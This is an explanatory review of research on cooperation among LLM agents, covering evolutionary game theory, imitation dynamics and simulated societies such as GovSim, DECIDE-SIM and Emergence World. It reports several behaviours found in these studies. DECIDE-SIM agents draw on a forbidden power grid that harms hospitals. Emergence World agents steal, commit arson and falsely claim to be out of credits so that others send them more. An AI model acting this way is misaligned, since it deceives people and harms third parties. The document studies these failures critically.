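The effect of memory also varies. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with live agents that remembered 2, 5 or 10 games. Longer memory made groups settle more slowly on decentralised networks. On centralised networks it made them settle faster, but often into several local conventions instead of one. The agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' study remembered five games and their groups could still flip, so memory does not rule out tipping.

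Memory may only delay a flip in a group's shared position. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that adopt whichever of two conventions they have seen more often around them. Agents with longer memory were slower to change, but when committed agents could move around the network, the whole group eventually changed sides in most set-ups. A group that looks stable after 30 rounds might therefore flip after 3,000. To find out whether memory prevents a flip or only delays it, testers need to run the same agents with and without memory for at least as long as the real system will operate.

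## Which agents spread when successful ones are copied

People choosing an assistant may copy those who get better results, rather than follow the majority as the agents in the conformity experiments did. On the shared online service, a user whose jobs keep stalling might ask a colleague with faster results which model and instructions she uses, then switch to them. This is payoff-biased imitation, in which agents or users tend to copy those with higher payoffs. It can fill a population with selfish assistants even if no user wants this. Researchers can use evolutionary game theory to work out where such copying leads.

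### What it takes to resist newcomers

Let E(A, B) be the payoff of an agent that uses strategy A against an agent that uses B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if one of these conditions holds for every other strategy B:

- E(A, A) > E(B, A), so a newcomer does worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself.
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B), so a newcomer keeps up at first but falls behind as newcomers start to meet each other.

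Suppose that agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last action, while a defector always defects. Their average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Defector** | 1.4 | 1 |

Neither strategy can spread when only a few agents use it, because those agents earn less than the rest. A few defectors among reciprocators earn about 1.4 while the reciprocators earn 3, and a few reciprocators among defectors earn about 0.9 while the defectors earn 1.

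The result changes if the newcomer reciprocates for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. This agent earns 3.2 against reciprocators, so it spreads among them. It is a realistic newcomer, because Willis and colleagues found that the strategies language models write under selfish instructions almost always defect in the last round. Whether cooperation appears stable therefore depends on which newcomers the researcher allowed.

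### From payoffs to shares

The replicator equation, which earlier showed cooperation declining, also has a general form. If a share *x* of the population uses a strategy, *f* is its average payoff and *F* is the average payoff of the whole population, then

rate of change of *x* = *x*(*f* − *F*).

If 20% of agents are reciprocators and everyone meets at random, a reciprocator earns 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.32 and a defector earns 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.08. The population average is 1.128, so the share of reciprocators grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1.32 − 1.128), or about 3.8 percentage points per unit of time. If only 5% are reciprocators, they earn 1.005 and defectors earn 1.02, so the share of reciprocators shrinks. Reciprocators spread only when they make up more than one in 17 agents, or about 6%.

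Payoffs change as the mix of agents changes, so an early ranking can mislead. *CoopEval* (2026) applies the replicator equation to a population of different language models. Qwen-30B had the second-best payoff when all the models were equally common, but it finished second from last.

To simulate individual users, researchers often use the copying rule from the collective-risk experiment, with a factor β that sets how strongly payoffs matter. The probability of copying is then

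1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the other user's lead. At β = 0, every comparison is a coin toss.

In the population with 20% reciprocators, the gap is 0.24. With β = 1, a defector that picks a reciprocator copies it 56% of the time, and a reciprocator that picks a defector copies it 44% of the time. If everyone compares once, 16% of the population are defectors that pick a reciprocator, and another 16% are reciprocators that pick a defector. As a result, 9.0% of the population switches to reciprocating and 7.0% switches away, so the share of reciprocators rises from 20% to 21.9%. With β = 10, it would rise to 33%.

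### Chance in small populations

Because copying is partly random, a better strategy can die out. Suppose that a newcomer's strategy always earns 0.1 more than its rival, β is 1 and agents reconsider one at a time. In a population of *N*, the strategy eventually takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−0.1))/(1 − e^(−0.1*N*)).

With 20 agents, the better strategy takes over in 11% of runs and disappears in the other 89%. A strategy that always earns 0.1 less still takes over in 1.6% of runs. With 512 agents, the better strategy has about the same chance of taking over, 9.5%, but the worse one has almost none.

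Whether reciprocators spread also depends on how many arrive together. In a population of 20 that is otherwise all defectors, one or two reciprocators earn less than the defectors, but three earn more. Reciprocators that arrive rarely and one at a time therefore need luck to get started, while copying favours a group of three from the beginning.

A single evolutionary run is therefore weak evidence. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 500 runs for each condition, using strategies that models wrote for a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. When the runs started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, cooperation was the most common end state for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

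The payoffs help explain this result. With Claude 4.6 and the default prompt, cooperative strategies did better than aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent: they averaged 2.98 to 1.89 against cooperative opponents, and 1.89 to 1.00 against aggressive ones. This is presumably because they stopped cooperating with partners that exploited them. That defence is harder to use in a large anonymous group, where withholding cooperation also hurts the agents that cooperated.

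### Selfish and collective instructions

Willis and colleagues studied such groups in games with up to 256 agents. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort. Each model wrote strategies as code under either a collective instruction, with a word such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, with a word such as "opportunistic". The models wrote 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, for a total of 9,216.

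They played 20 rounds of one of three games:

- **Public goods.** The group doubles all contributions and shares them equally, as in the earlier example.
- **Collective risk.** Every agent receives 2 units in a round if at least half of the group contributes. An agent that does not contribute also keeps 1 unit. Unlike the earlier climate game, there is no lottery.
- **Common resource.** Agents harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. Harvesting intensively doubles an agent's take. If everyone does so when the stock is full, nothing is left to regrow.

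In the test that ran every program on all possible histories, the strategies cooperated this often:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, collective** | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| **Claude, selfish** | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| **Gemini, collective** | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| **Gemini, selfish** | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| **GPT, collective** | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| **GPT, selfish** | 9% | 24% | 15% |

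The instructions generally had the intended effect, although models interpreted them differently. The word "collective" was an exception in the common resource game. With all three models, strategies written under that word were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under the other three collective words.

The team then mixed each model's selfish and collective strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every agent had a selfish instruction. Groups of Claude or GPT agents collapsed once the share of agents with a collective instruction fell to around 40%, and mostly selfish GPT groups came close to the lowest possible welfare. In the collective-risk game, groups did best when about half of the agents had a collective instruction, because contributions beyond that level were wasted. Gemini managed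 the common resource well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 it reached only half of the possible welfare even when every agent had a collective instruction.

### After 2,000 generations of copying

Finally, the team simulated 512 users who could switch model and instruction. In each generation, the computer drew random groups until every user's agent had played four games. Each user then compared payoffs with one random user and applied the imitation rule with β = 1. When users switched, they copied the other user's model and instruction but drew a new program from the matching set, because people rarely know exactly what strategy an assistant follows. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of randomly changing model and the same chance of randomly changing instruction.

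The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
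| **Common resource** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The welfare figures are not comparable across games. In the collective-risk game, the worst outcome is falling one contribution short, so 64 agents that never contribute would still score 24%. The score of 23% is therefore no better than if no agent had contributed.

In the public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount, so welfare efficiency equals the share of choices that were contributions. In groups of 64, agents contributed 4% of the time, although 11% of them had a collective instruction. The agents with that instruction must have refused to contribute in most rounds, as conditional cooperators do when surrounded by free-riders. In groups of four, agents contributed 65% of the time, although only 40% had a collective instruction, so the selfish agents must have contributed at least four times in ten. Counting users' instructions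 is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what their agents do.

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with weaker and stronger selection, and with 16 games per generation instead of four. Each cell gives the welfare efficiency for public goods, collective risk and the common resource, in that order.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main result (β = 1)** | 65%, 57%, 91% | 4%, 23%, 15% |
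| **Weaker selection (β = 0.25)** | 71%, 67%, 83% | 19%, 26%, 24% |
| **Stronger selection (β = 4)** | 49%, 56%, 94% | 1%, 24%, 8% |
| **16 games per generation** | 63%, 57%, 90% | 4%, 23%, 14% |

Large groups had lower welfare under every setting. Stronger selection usually lowered welfare too, but it raised welfare for groups of four sharing a resource, even though the share of collective users fell from 56% to 12%. Gemini agents with a selfish instruction had taken over 87% of the population, and in small groups they conserved the resource.

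Selection in the main result was fairly weak. The researchers rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so with β = 1 even the largest possible payoff gap gives only a 73% chance of copying, and a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%. They also warn that the model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything else users value besides payoff. The simulation shows where copying leads after 2,000 generations, but not how long a real market would take to reach that point.

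### Does group size cause the collapse?

In these games, an agent also gains less by cooperating when the group is larger. With the public goods multiplier fixed at 2, a contributor's own return falls from 0.5 in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common resource game, one agent harvesting intensively from a full stock cuts the next round's stock to 84% of capacity in a group of four, but only to 99% in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, if the others each contribute half the time, one agent's contribution decides the outcome in 38% of rounds with four players and 10% with 64.

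A researcher could separate the effect of group size from the effect of incentive in the public goods game by raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64, which restores the return of 0.5. Willis and colleagues did not run this version, but two simplified models suggest what might happen.

In the first case, some agents are conditional contributors, which contribute in round 1 and continue only while everyone else does. The rest are free-riders, which never contribute. Groups form at random and play 20 rounds. Conditional contributors lose a little in round 1 if their group includes free-riders, but gain in every later round if everyone in the group is a conditional contributor. They spread only if they are common enough for such groups to form.

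In the second, agents either always or never contribute, but similar agents tend to meet. Each partner has the same strategy as the agent with probability *r*, and otherwise comes from the population at random. With multiplier *k* and group size *n*, contributors spread if

(*k*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] > 1.

| | 4 agents, multiplier 2 | 64 agents, multiplier 2 | 64 agents, multiplier 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
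| **Own return per unit** | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| **Share of conditional contributors needed** | 30% | 95% | 89% |
| ***r* needed for unconditional contributors** | 33% | 49% | 2% |

In the first model, cooperation is harder in large groups even with the better incentive, because one free-rider is enough to stop it and a large group is more likely to contain one. A more forgiving rule would let more groups keep cooperating, but free-riders in those groups would then earn more than contributors. In the second model, the better incentive reverses the effect of group size, so cooperation spreads more easily in the group of 64 than in the group of four.

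On this evidence, copying is likely to produce bad outcomes in large groups whose members meet at random and each bear only a tiny share of the harm they cause, but not necessarily in all large groups. Many shared online services probably meet both conditions. A project whose benefit to each member stays the same as more people join might not.

Raising the multiplier is not a perfectly controlled test either, because each contribution then adds 31 units to the group's total instead of 1. The opposite test, with a return of 0.03 in a group of four, is impossible because it would need a multiplier of 0.125, and contributing would then reduce the group's total.

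### When groups compete

Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users survived in groups of four because of group selection. Contributors can earn less than free-riders within a mixed group and still earn more on average across groups if many of them are in successful groups. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the firefighting robot example. Suppose one public goods group has four contributors and another has one contributor and three free-riders. In the mixed group, the contributor gets 0.5 and each free-rider gets 1.5. But across both groups, the five contributors average 1.7 and the free-riders average 1.5.

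Collective users do not seem to have needed lucky groupings in the simulation. Their share in the public goods game stayed at 40% when each agent played 16 games instead of four, which averaged out more of the luck. A likely reason is that some strategies were conditional, meaning that agents cooperated only when enough others did. If every agent either always or never contributed and groups of four formed at random, free-riders would earn 0.5 more per round on average than contributors, whatever the proportion of each.

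The groups in this simulation also dissolved after each game and never competed as groups. Other models let successful groups grow, split or replace weaker ones. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) describes such a model, in which restrained use of a resource prevails under a much wider range of conditions than in a fully mixed population. The effect is strongest when groups are small and agents rarely move between them. Frequent movement makes the groups more alike, so competition between them has few differences to act on.

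A group of AI agents might be a company's team of assistants. If a client replaces the whole team when it performs badly, teamwork can benefit even a member that does less well than its colleagues. If a manager instead copies the highest-scoring member within the team, free-riding can spread even though it hurts the team. The same difference explains why different agents won at high risk in populations of 6 and 30 in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*.

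How groups replace each other also matters. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) describes individuals who play within groups that also play against each other. Some cooperation survived under nearly every replacement rule. It required local competition, but not selection of the best or worst group in the whole system.

Language models might also choose differently from the users in these simulations. *When groups attract* (2026) asked models from six families which rule they would use to choose whom to imitate, and the models tended to favour one based on both individual and group success. When prompted with an identity focused on individual success, they were less likely to contribute to a public good. These are stated choices, which may differ from what agents do when they can see a high earner to copy.

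### When copying also rewrites the prompt

Users may edit a successful prompt instead of copying it exactly, and the edits can push behaviour in one direction even if success has no influence. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early experiment with language models, left this possibility open. Twelve agents played a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. The more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not change reliably with Gemini 1.5. Cooperation could have risen with Claude because cooperative agents survived or because the model tended to write more cooperative strategies each time.

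In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, and all earned 100 units per answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged 1 unit per token of output. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, the researchers removed two random agents per round and rewrote the prompts of random survivors.

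| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The increase in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it is large enough to matter when estimating the effect of selection. In the market with fines, that estimate is 57 points if the last round is compared with the first, but only 27 points if final accuracy is compared with the control's.

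Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens, although the market never rewarded wrong answers. Agents that gave short answers stayed solvent, but they made more mistakes because they left out the working. None of them could have planned this, because they did not know the payment rule and received no feedback. The experiment tested only arithmetic, but if checking who might be harmed also takes tokens, the same pressure could favor agents that skip those checks.

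Chance also had a large role. In 8 of the 10 runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, so any unrelated habit in that founder's prompt could have spread with it. The final agents did not all descend from a single founder in any run without selection.

Cooperation can also survive when prompts evolve. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several networks while their prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in English, French and Hindi, but its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected. Selfish agents also did poorly in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, a simulation of hunter-gatherers.

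### Moral agents that undermine their own demand

In all these studies, the agents or their prompts evolve. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) instead analyses how people's preferences might evolve when they choose agents to act for them. Two strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each first picks either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, then sees which the other picked. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 3 points more than its material payoff. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

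Without a moral AI, and with material payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a conditional cooperator who expects cooperation with probability *p* values cooperating at 6*p* and defecting at 1 + 4*p*, and so prefers to cooperate only if *p* is above 1/2. So if fewer than half of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1.

A visible moral AI changes this because other conditional cooperators can see the commitment and cooperate in response. If a share *x* of people are conditional cooperators, the first to adopt a moral AI values the result at 6*x*, compared with 1 for mutual defection, so adoption starts once *x* is above 1/6.

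If *x* is 30%, about 53% of conditional cooperators adopt a moral AI, which is 16% of the population. Average material payoffs are then:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator with a moral AI** | 0.90 |
| **Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI** | 1.32 |
| **Selfish person** | 1.64 |

Conditional cooperators earn 1.10 on average, so both they and selfish people earn more than the 1 they would get without a moral AI. But selfish people gain more, because they can exploit anyone whose agent cannot defect. Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher material payoffs spread, so the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches 1/6, when nobody uses a moral AI. Without the technology, their share would have stayed at 30%, since everyone would have defected and earned the same.

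Making the commitment less visible and making it less strict have opposite effects. If people see the other person's choice of AI only 80% of the time, adoption ends sooner and the decline stops at about 21%. If the choice is always visible but the constraint fails 10% of the time, a moral AI is slightly more attractive and the decline continues to about 15.5%.

The result can reverse if people are allowed to refuse to interact. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses a moral AI and turns away anyone who does not. Everyone then earns 3, so the share of conditional cooperators no longer falls. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model does not determine which equilibrium a population would reach.

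The erosion also depends on the moral AI being simple enough to cooperate even when it can see that the other agent is free to defect. Ao and Wu cite earlier work in which programs can sustain cooperation, even in a single game, by inspecting each other's code. The model also assumes that preferences evolve slowly while the available AI systems stay the same. But developers could release many new systems, including ones that refuse to deal with unconstrained agents, before people's preferences changed noticeably.

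## What open-ended simulated societies show

In a matrix game, agents choose from a short list of actions and the researcher sets the payoffs. An open-ended simulation places LLM agents in a small world for days or weeks and lets them decide what to do. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) describes an early example, Smallville, which Stanford researchers built in 2023 with 25 agents. After a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, the agents asked each other out on dates.

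Such a world adds several things to a game:

- **Memory** lets an agent return a favour or retaliate days later.
- **Conversation** lets agents negotiate, but also lie.
- **Places** limit who can meet and what they can do there.
- **A large set of actions** lets agents behave in ways the researcher did not foresee.
- **Changeable rules** let the group tax, reward or expel its members.

Each addition makes the world more like a real deployment, but also adds another possible cause for whatever happens.

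### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, which adds only memory and conversation to a shared-resource problem. MoralSim later adapted it. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. The run lasts 12 months unless the lake collapses, which happens if fewer than 5 tons remain.

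The group can sustainably take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year at the sustainable rate.

Most models failed the GovSim test, and even the best one sustained its resources for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. *Survival at Any Cost?* attributes cooperation in GovSim to communication. Groups also did better when the prompt told agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues treat this as a form of moral reasoning, but the prompt also gives agents the result of a calculation they would otherwise have to do themselves, and either could explain the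 improvement.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025 and confirmed that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the resource and that smaller ones failed without the extra prompt. They also tested newer models, Japanese instructions and mixed groups, in which stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. The problem still occurs with more recent models, and large groups had low welfare in Willis and colleagues' common resource game.

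### A power supply that hospitals need

*Survival at Any Cost?* adds locations that agents move between and people outside the group whom they can harm. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of power per turn. An agent can go to one room to draw up to 5 units from a shared battery, or to another to take 10 units from a power grid. Agents read in the prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it is forbidden and harms people. Agents that meet at a table can also give each other power.

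The researchers varied the amount of power available across three conditions. When power is scarce, all four agents can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, the agents start with enough power to survive without drawing any. These two conditions show whether agents harm people even when they don't need to.

Some agents used the grid. The study covered 11 models and 570 runs, and the worst groups used the grid up to 36 times in a run even when power was abundant. Using it 36 times would supply 360 units, but four agents use only 52 in the whole game, so survival cannot explain this much use. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B almost never used the grid, even when power was scarce. Scarcity substantially increased grid use in nearly half of the models. Agents almost never gave each other power. Only half of the agents that avoided the grid survived,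 although they could all have survived by cooperating.

The researchers also gave agents a "guilt" score that rose when they used the grid and a "satisfaction" score that rose when they helped or met others. Once a score was high enough, the prompt described the feeling. This reduced use of the grid by up to 54% and increased cooperation by more than 1,000%, though the increase in cooperation is less impressive than it sounds because cooperation started near zero. Telling an agent that it feels guilty is also a kind of moral framing, so the improvement may have come from the added words rather than from anything like an emotion.

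DECIDE-SIM can separate need from greed because the researchers changed only the supply of power in the simulated world. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Moral types among hunter-gatherers

In the hunter-gatherer simulation mentioned earlier, from *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), each agent has one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also care about relatives. Reciprocal agents help those who show similar concern for others, while universal agents help everyone. Agents lose health over time and regain it by gathering plants, which is safe, or by hunting, which is dangerous but easier in a group. They can also talk, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their type.

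Zhou and colleagues ran this world 20 times across four settings, which differed in factors such as whether agents could see each other's type and how much they could talk before acting. Universal and reciprocal agents survived most consistently, and selfish agents did badly. The most successful type changed between settings, which the researchers attribute mainly to the effort of judging other agents' morals.

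The simulated world's rules partly determine how selfish agents fare. Newborns have very little health and typically need food from their parents, but the prompt defines selfish agents as having children without caring for them. Zhou and colleagues chose this definition because selfish agents that fed their children would be hard to distinguish from kin-focused ones. The choice is reasonable, but it means selfish families may die out because they neglect their children, even if selfishness towards other adults benefits them. A version in which newborns can feed themselves would show how much this neglect affects the result.

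Twenty runs across four settings is an average of five per setting, so chance could strongly affect the results. Even if a moral type survives in all four runs of a setting, its true survival rate could be as low as about 40%, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would survive all four runs with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, just above the interval's 2.5% cut-off. (A one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end, gives 47%.) Five survivals out of five raise the two-sided limit only to 48%, and reaching 90% takes about 35 runs without a failure.

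A few runs can still reveal a very large difference. If a type survives in all four runs of one setting and none of four in another, chance would produce a split this complete only about 3% of the time. But a difference between four out of four and two out of four could easily arise by chance. Adding more agents to each run does not make up for having few runs, because agents in the same world affect each other, and a famine that kills all of them counts as one result.

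### Five towns for fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the New York company Emergence AI, describes the most elaborate of these experiments, with five simulated towns of ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. Every town had the same roles and starting resources, more than 40 places to visit, over 120 tools, and access to real news and weather. The agents could change the town's constitution, create new tools or remove a member if 70% of them agreed.

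An agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits from another agent or steal them.

The company's first account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the crime totals below. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

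| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 352 | 15 |

All the agents in the Grok town were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents all died within a week because they did not do what they needed to survive, yet their town would rank second best if the towns were judged only by crime.

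The company says it ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and published one run of each that it considered representative. It reports that the other runs had the same general outcome. If so, differences as large as ten survivors compared with none are unlikely to be luck. But the exact figures come from a single run of each town and are not entirely consistent. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent lists 237 violations, while the company reports 352 crimes. They also put the number of fires set by an agent called Flora at 28 in one part of their account and 56 in another.

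The voting figures are also hard to interpret. In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues describe as rubber-stamping. But a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer, so the other three might never have voted. The 58 proposals received 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each, which fits this. The 98% figure therefore overstates how united the Claude agents were, although they probably did agree more than agents in other towns, where the same rule applied.

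### What the prompts told the agents

The prompts described the crimes as illegal but also drew attention to them. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, then added that physical violence was criminal. It explained how to steal, then immediately described theft as illegal and risky. The arson tool's description called it an extreme crime, to be used only if the agent's character was driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos. Some roles also encouraged trouble. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can".

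In *Break my instrument before I run it*, Choquette (2026) argues that when a simulation includes a destructive tool, "the crime is built into the affordance". Choquette is developing a rival simulation without such tools, but anyone can check the argument against the published prompts. Akkil and colleagues included the tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas.

The towns all had the same tools and the Claude agents committed no crimes, so the objection does not explain why the towns differed, but it does affect how to interpret the difference. One model may treat the description of the arson tool as a warning, while another treats it as permission to play a dramatic character. The second model might never damage anything when working as an office assistant. The comparison also depends on which versions were tested, not just which companies made them. All four were cheaper versions, and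 the Grok model was a non-reasoning one.

It was less clear whether the rules prohibited lying. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions but elsewhere classify it as breaking no explicit rule, and none of the five articles in the original constitution forbids it. An agent that lied may therefore not have disobeyed its instructions.

### Did bad company corrupt the Claude agents?

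Emergence AI reports that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from other agents.

The evidence is one agent's behaviour on one day. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, of which three were violations, all by an agent called Kade. After Flora, an agent running on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than a learned norm, because Kade did not harm anyone else. The finding is still useful because a test among peaceful copies of the same model would never have provoked Kade this way.

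The violation rate of Grok's agents changed much more, from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. However, Grok had all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. In the Grok town, the first fight involved the conflict mediator, and the resource strategist committed the first theft. Gemini had both of those roles in the mixed town. Grok's lower rate could therefore come from its neighbours, its roles or both. Running the mixed town again with the models in different roles would help to separate these effects.

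Role and model do not fully explain how many violations an agent commits. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 violations, while the third, the conflict mediator, committed 3.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The company's account suggests this was because seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation than Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint.

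Akkil also told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread from agent to agent in the same way. That pattern could also arise if agents gather at the same event or respond to the same news. To test whether behaviour spreads between agents, the researchers could make copies of a town's saved state, add a hug or a punch to half of them, and compare what happens next.

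### Failures that nobody put on the list

The towns did reveal behaviour that a simpler game would have missed. The crime count, which covers punches, thefts and fires, was zero in the Claude town. But its agents repeatedly said that they had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked others to send one, when records showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

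These totals do not show that Claude is the least honest model. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so both towns had roughly one false claim per day. A message sent to five agents also counts as five claims, and the 29 messages flagged as deceptive in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Eleven of the 29 came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react.

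The researchers found these cases by having Gemini 2.5 Flash search all 70,489 actions for deception, then checking its findings against the records. The check was essential because only 12 of the 28 messages flagged in the mixed town were confirmed lies, and some of the others were truthful reports of theft or arson. Attempts were also a poor guide to results. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records confirm only two completed deals across all the towns, and no completed bribes.

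Even checking agents' claims against the records can mislead. The last three agents in the mixed town spent days preparing for a new member called Lux, and wrote it a welcome letter. Lux never existed, and Akkil and colleagues count one claim about it as misinformation. But the system that ran the town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, so the agents may have believed the official record, in which case the fault was in the simulation.

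Training data is another possible cause. Barrie and Tornberg (2025) made this objection to the naming game in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*. It is at least as plausible for a town of AI agents that can fall in love, start fires and vote to delete themselves, since there is a lot of fiction about such things.

Emergence AI does not present its findings as causal claims about the models. They are more useful as a source of hypotheses for smaller experiments. To study the false claims of poverty, a researcher could give four agents different numbers of credits, let them ask each other for help, and record how often they misstate what they have. In some groups, the agents would see each other's balances, and only some prompts would forbid lying. Such an experiment could be cheap enough to repeat many times. A 13-turn run of DECIDE-SIM costs about $0.15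 with GPT-4o, so at that price 100 runs in each of ten conditions would cost $150.

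## How to measure which assumptions drive a result

Researchers find out which design choices drive a simulation's result by changing them and measuring how much the outcome changes. This is called sensitivity analysis.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design-level changes, which alter the system itself, from representation-level changes, which alter only how the prompt describes it. Changing the network or the language model an agent runs on is a design-level change. So is cutting an agent's memory from ten rounds to two, because the agent loses information. Representation-level changes include turning an agent's instructions from a paragraph into a list, or showing it all ten rounds as sentences instead of a table.

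A researcher can learn something about how networks affect cooperation by removing half of the agents' links and checking whether cooperation falls. But if cooperation falls when the prompt is merely reformatted from a paragraph to a list, effects that the study attributes to the network may be due to the prompt.

### Why changing one thing at a time can mislead

Suppose a group plays a social dilemma on two networks, with two versions of the prompt that differ only in format. The share of cooperative choices is:

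| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Paragraph** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **List** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Changing one thing at a time can lead to different conclusions depending on where the researcher starts. A researcher who starts with the paragraph on network 1 will find that the list lowers cooperation by 0.7 and will naturally conclude that the network is irrelevant, because switching to network 2 changes nothing. This researcher never tries the list on network 2, where cooperation is 0.6 higher than with the list on network 1. Someone who started with the list on network 1 would have concluded that both choices matter a great deal.

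The two choices interact, so the effect of one depends on the other. This also happened in the search experiment described earlier, where the network affected earnings only after agents were told in one sentence to start at random. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) reports that most sensitivity analyses still change one factor at a time, and calls the result a "perfunctory test" of robustness.

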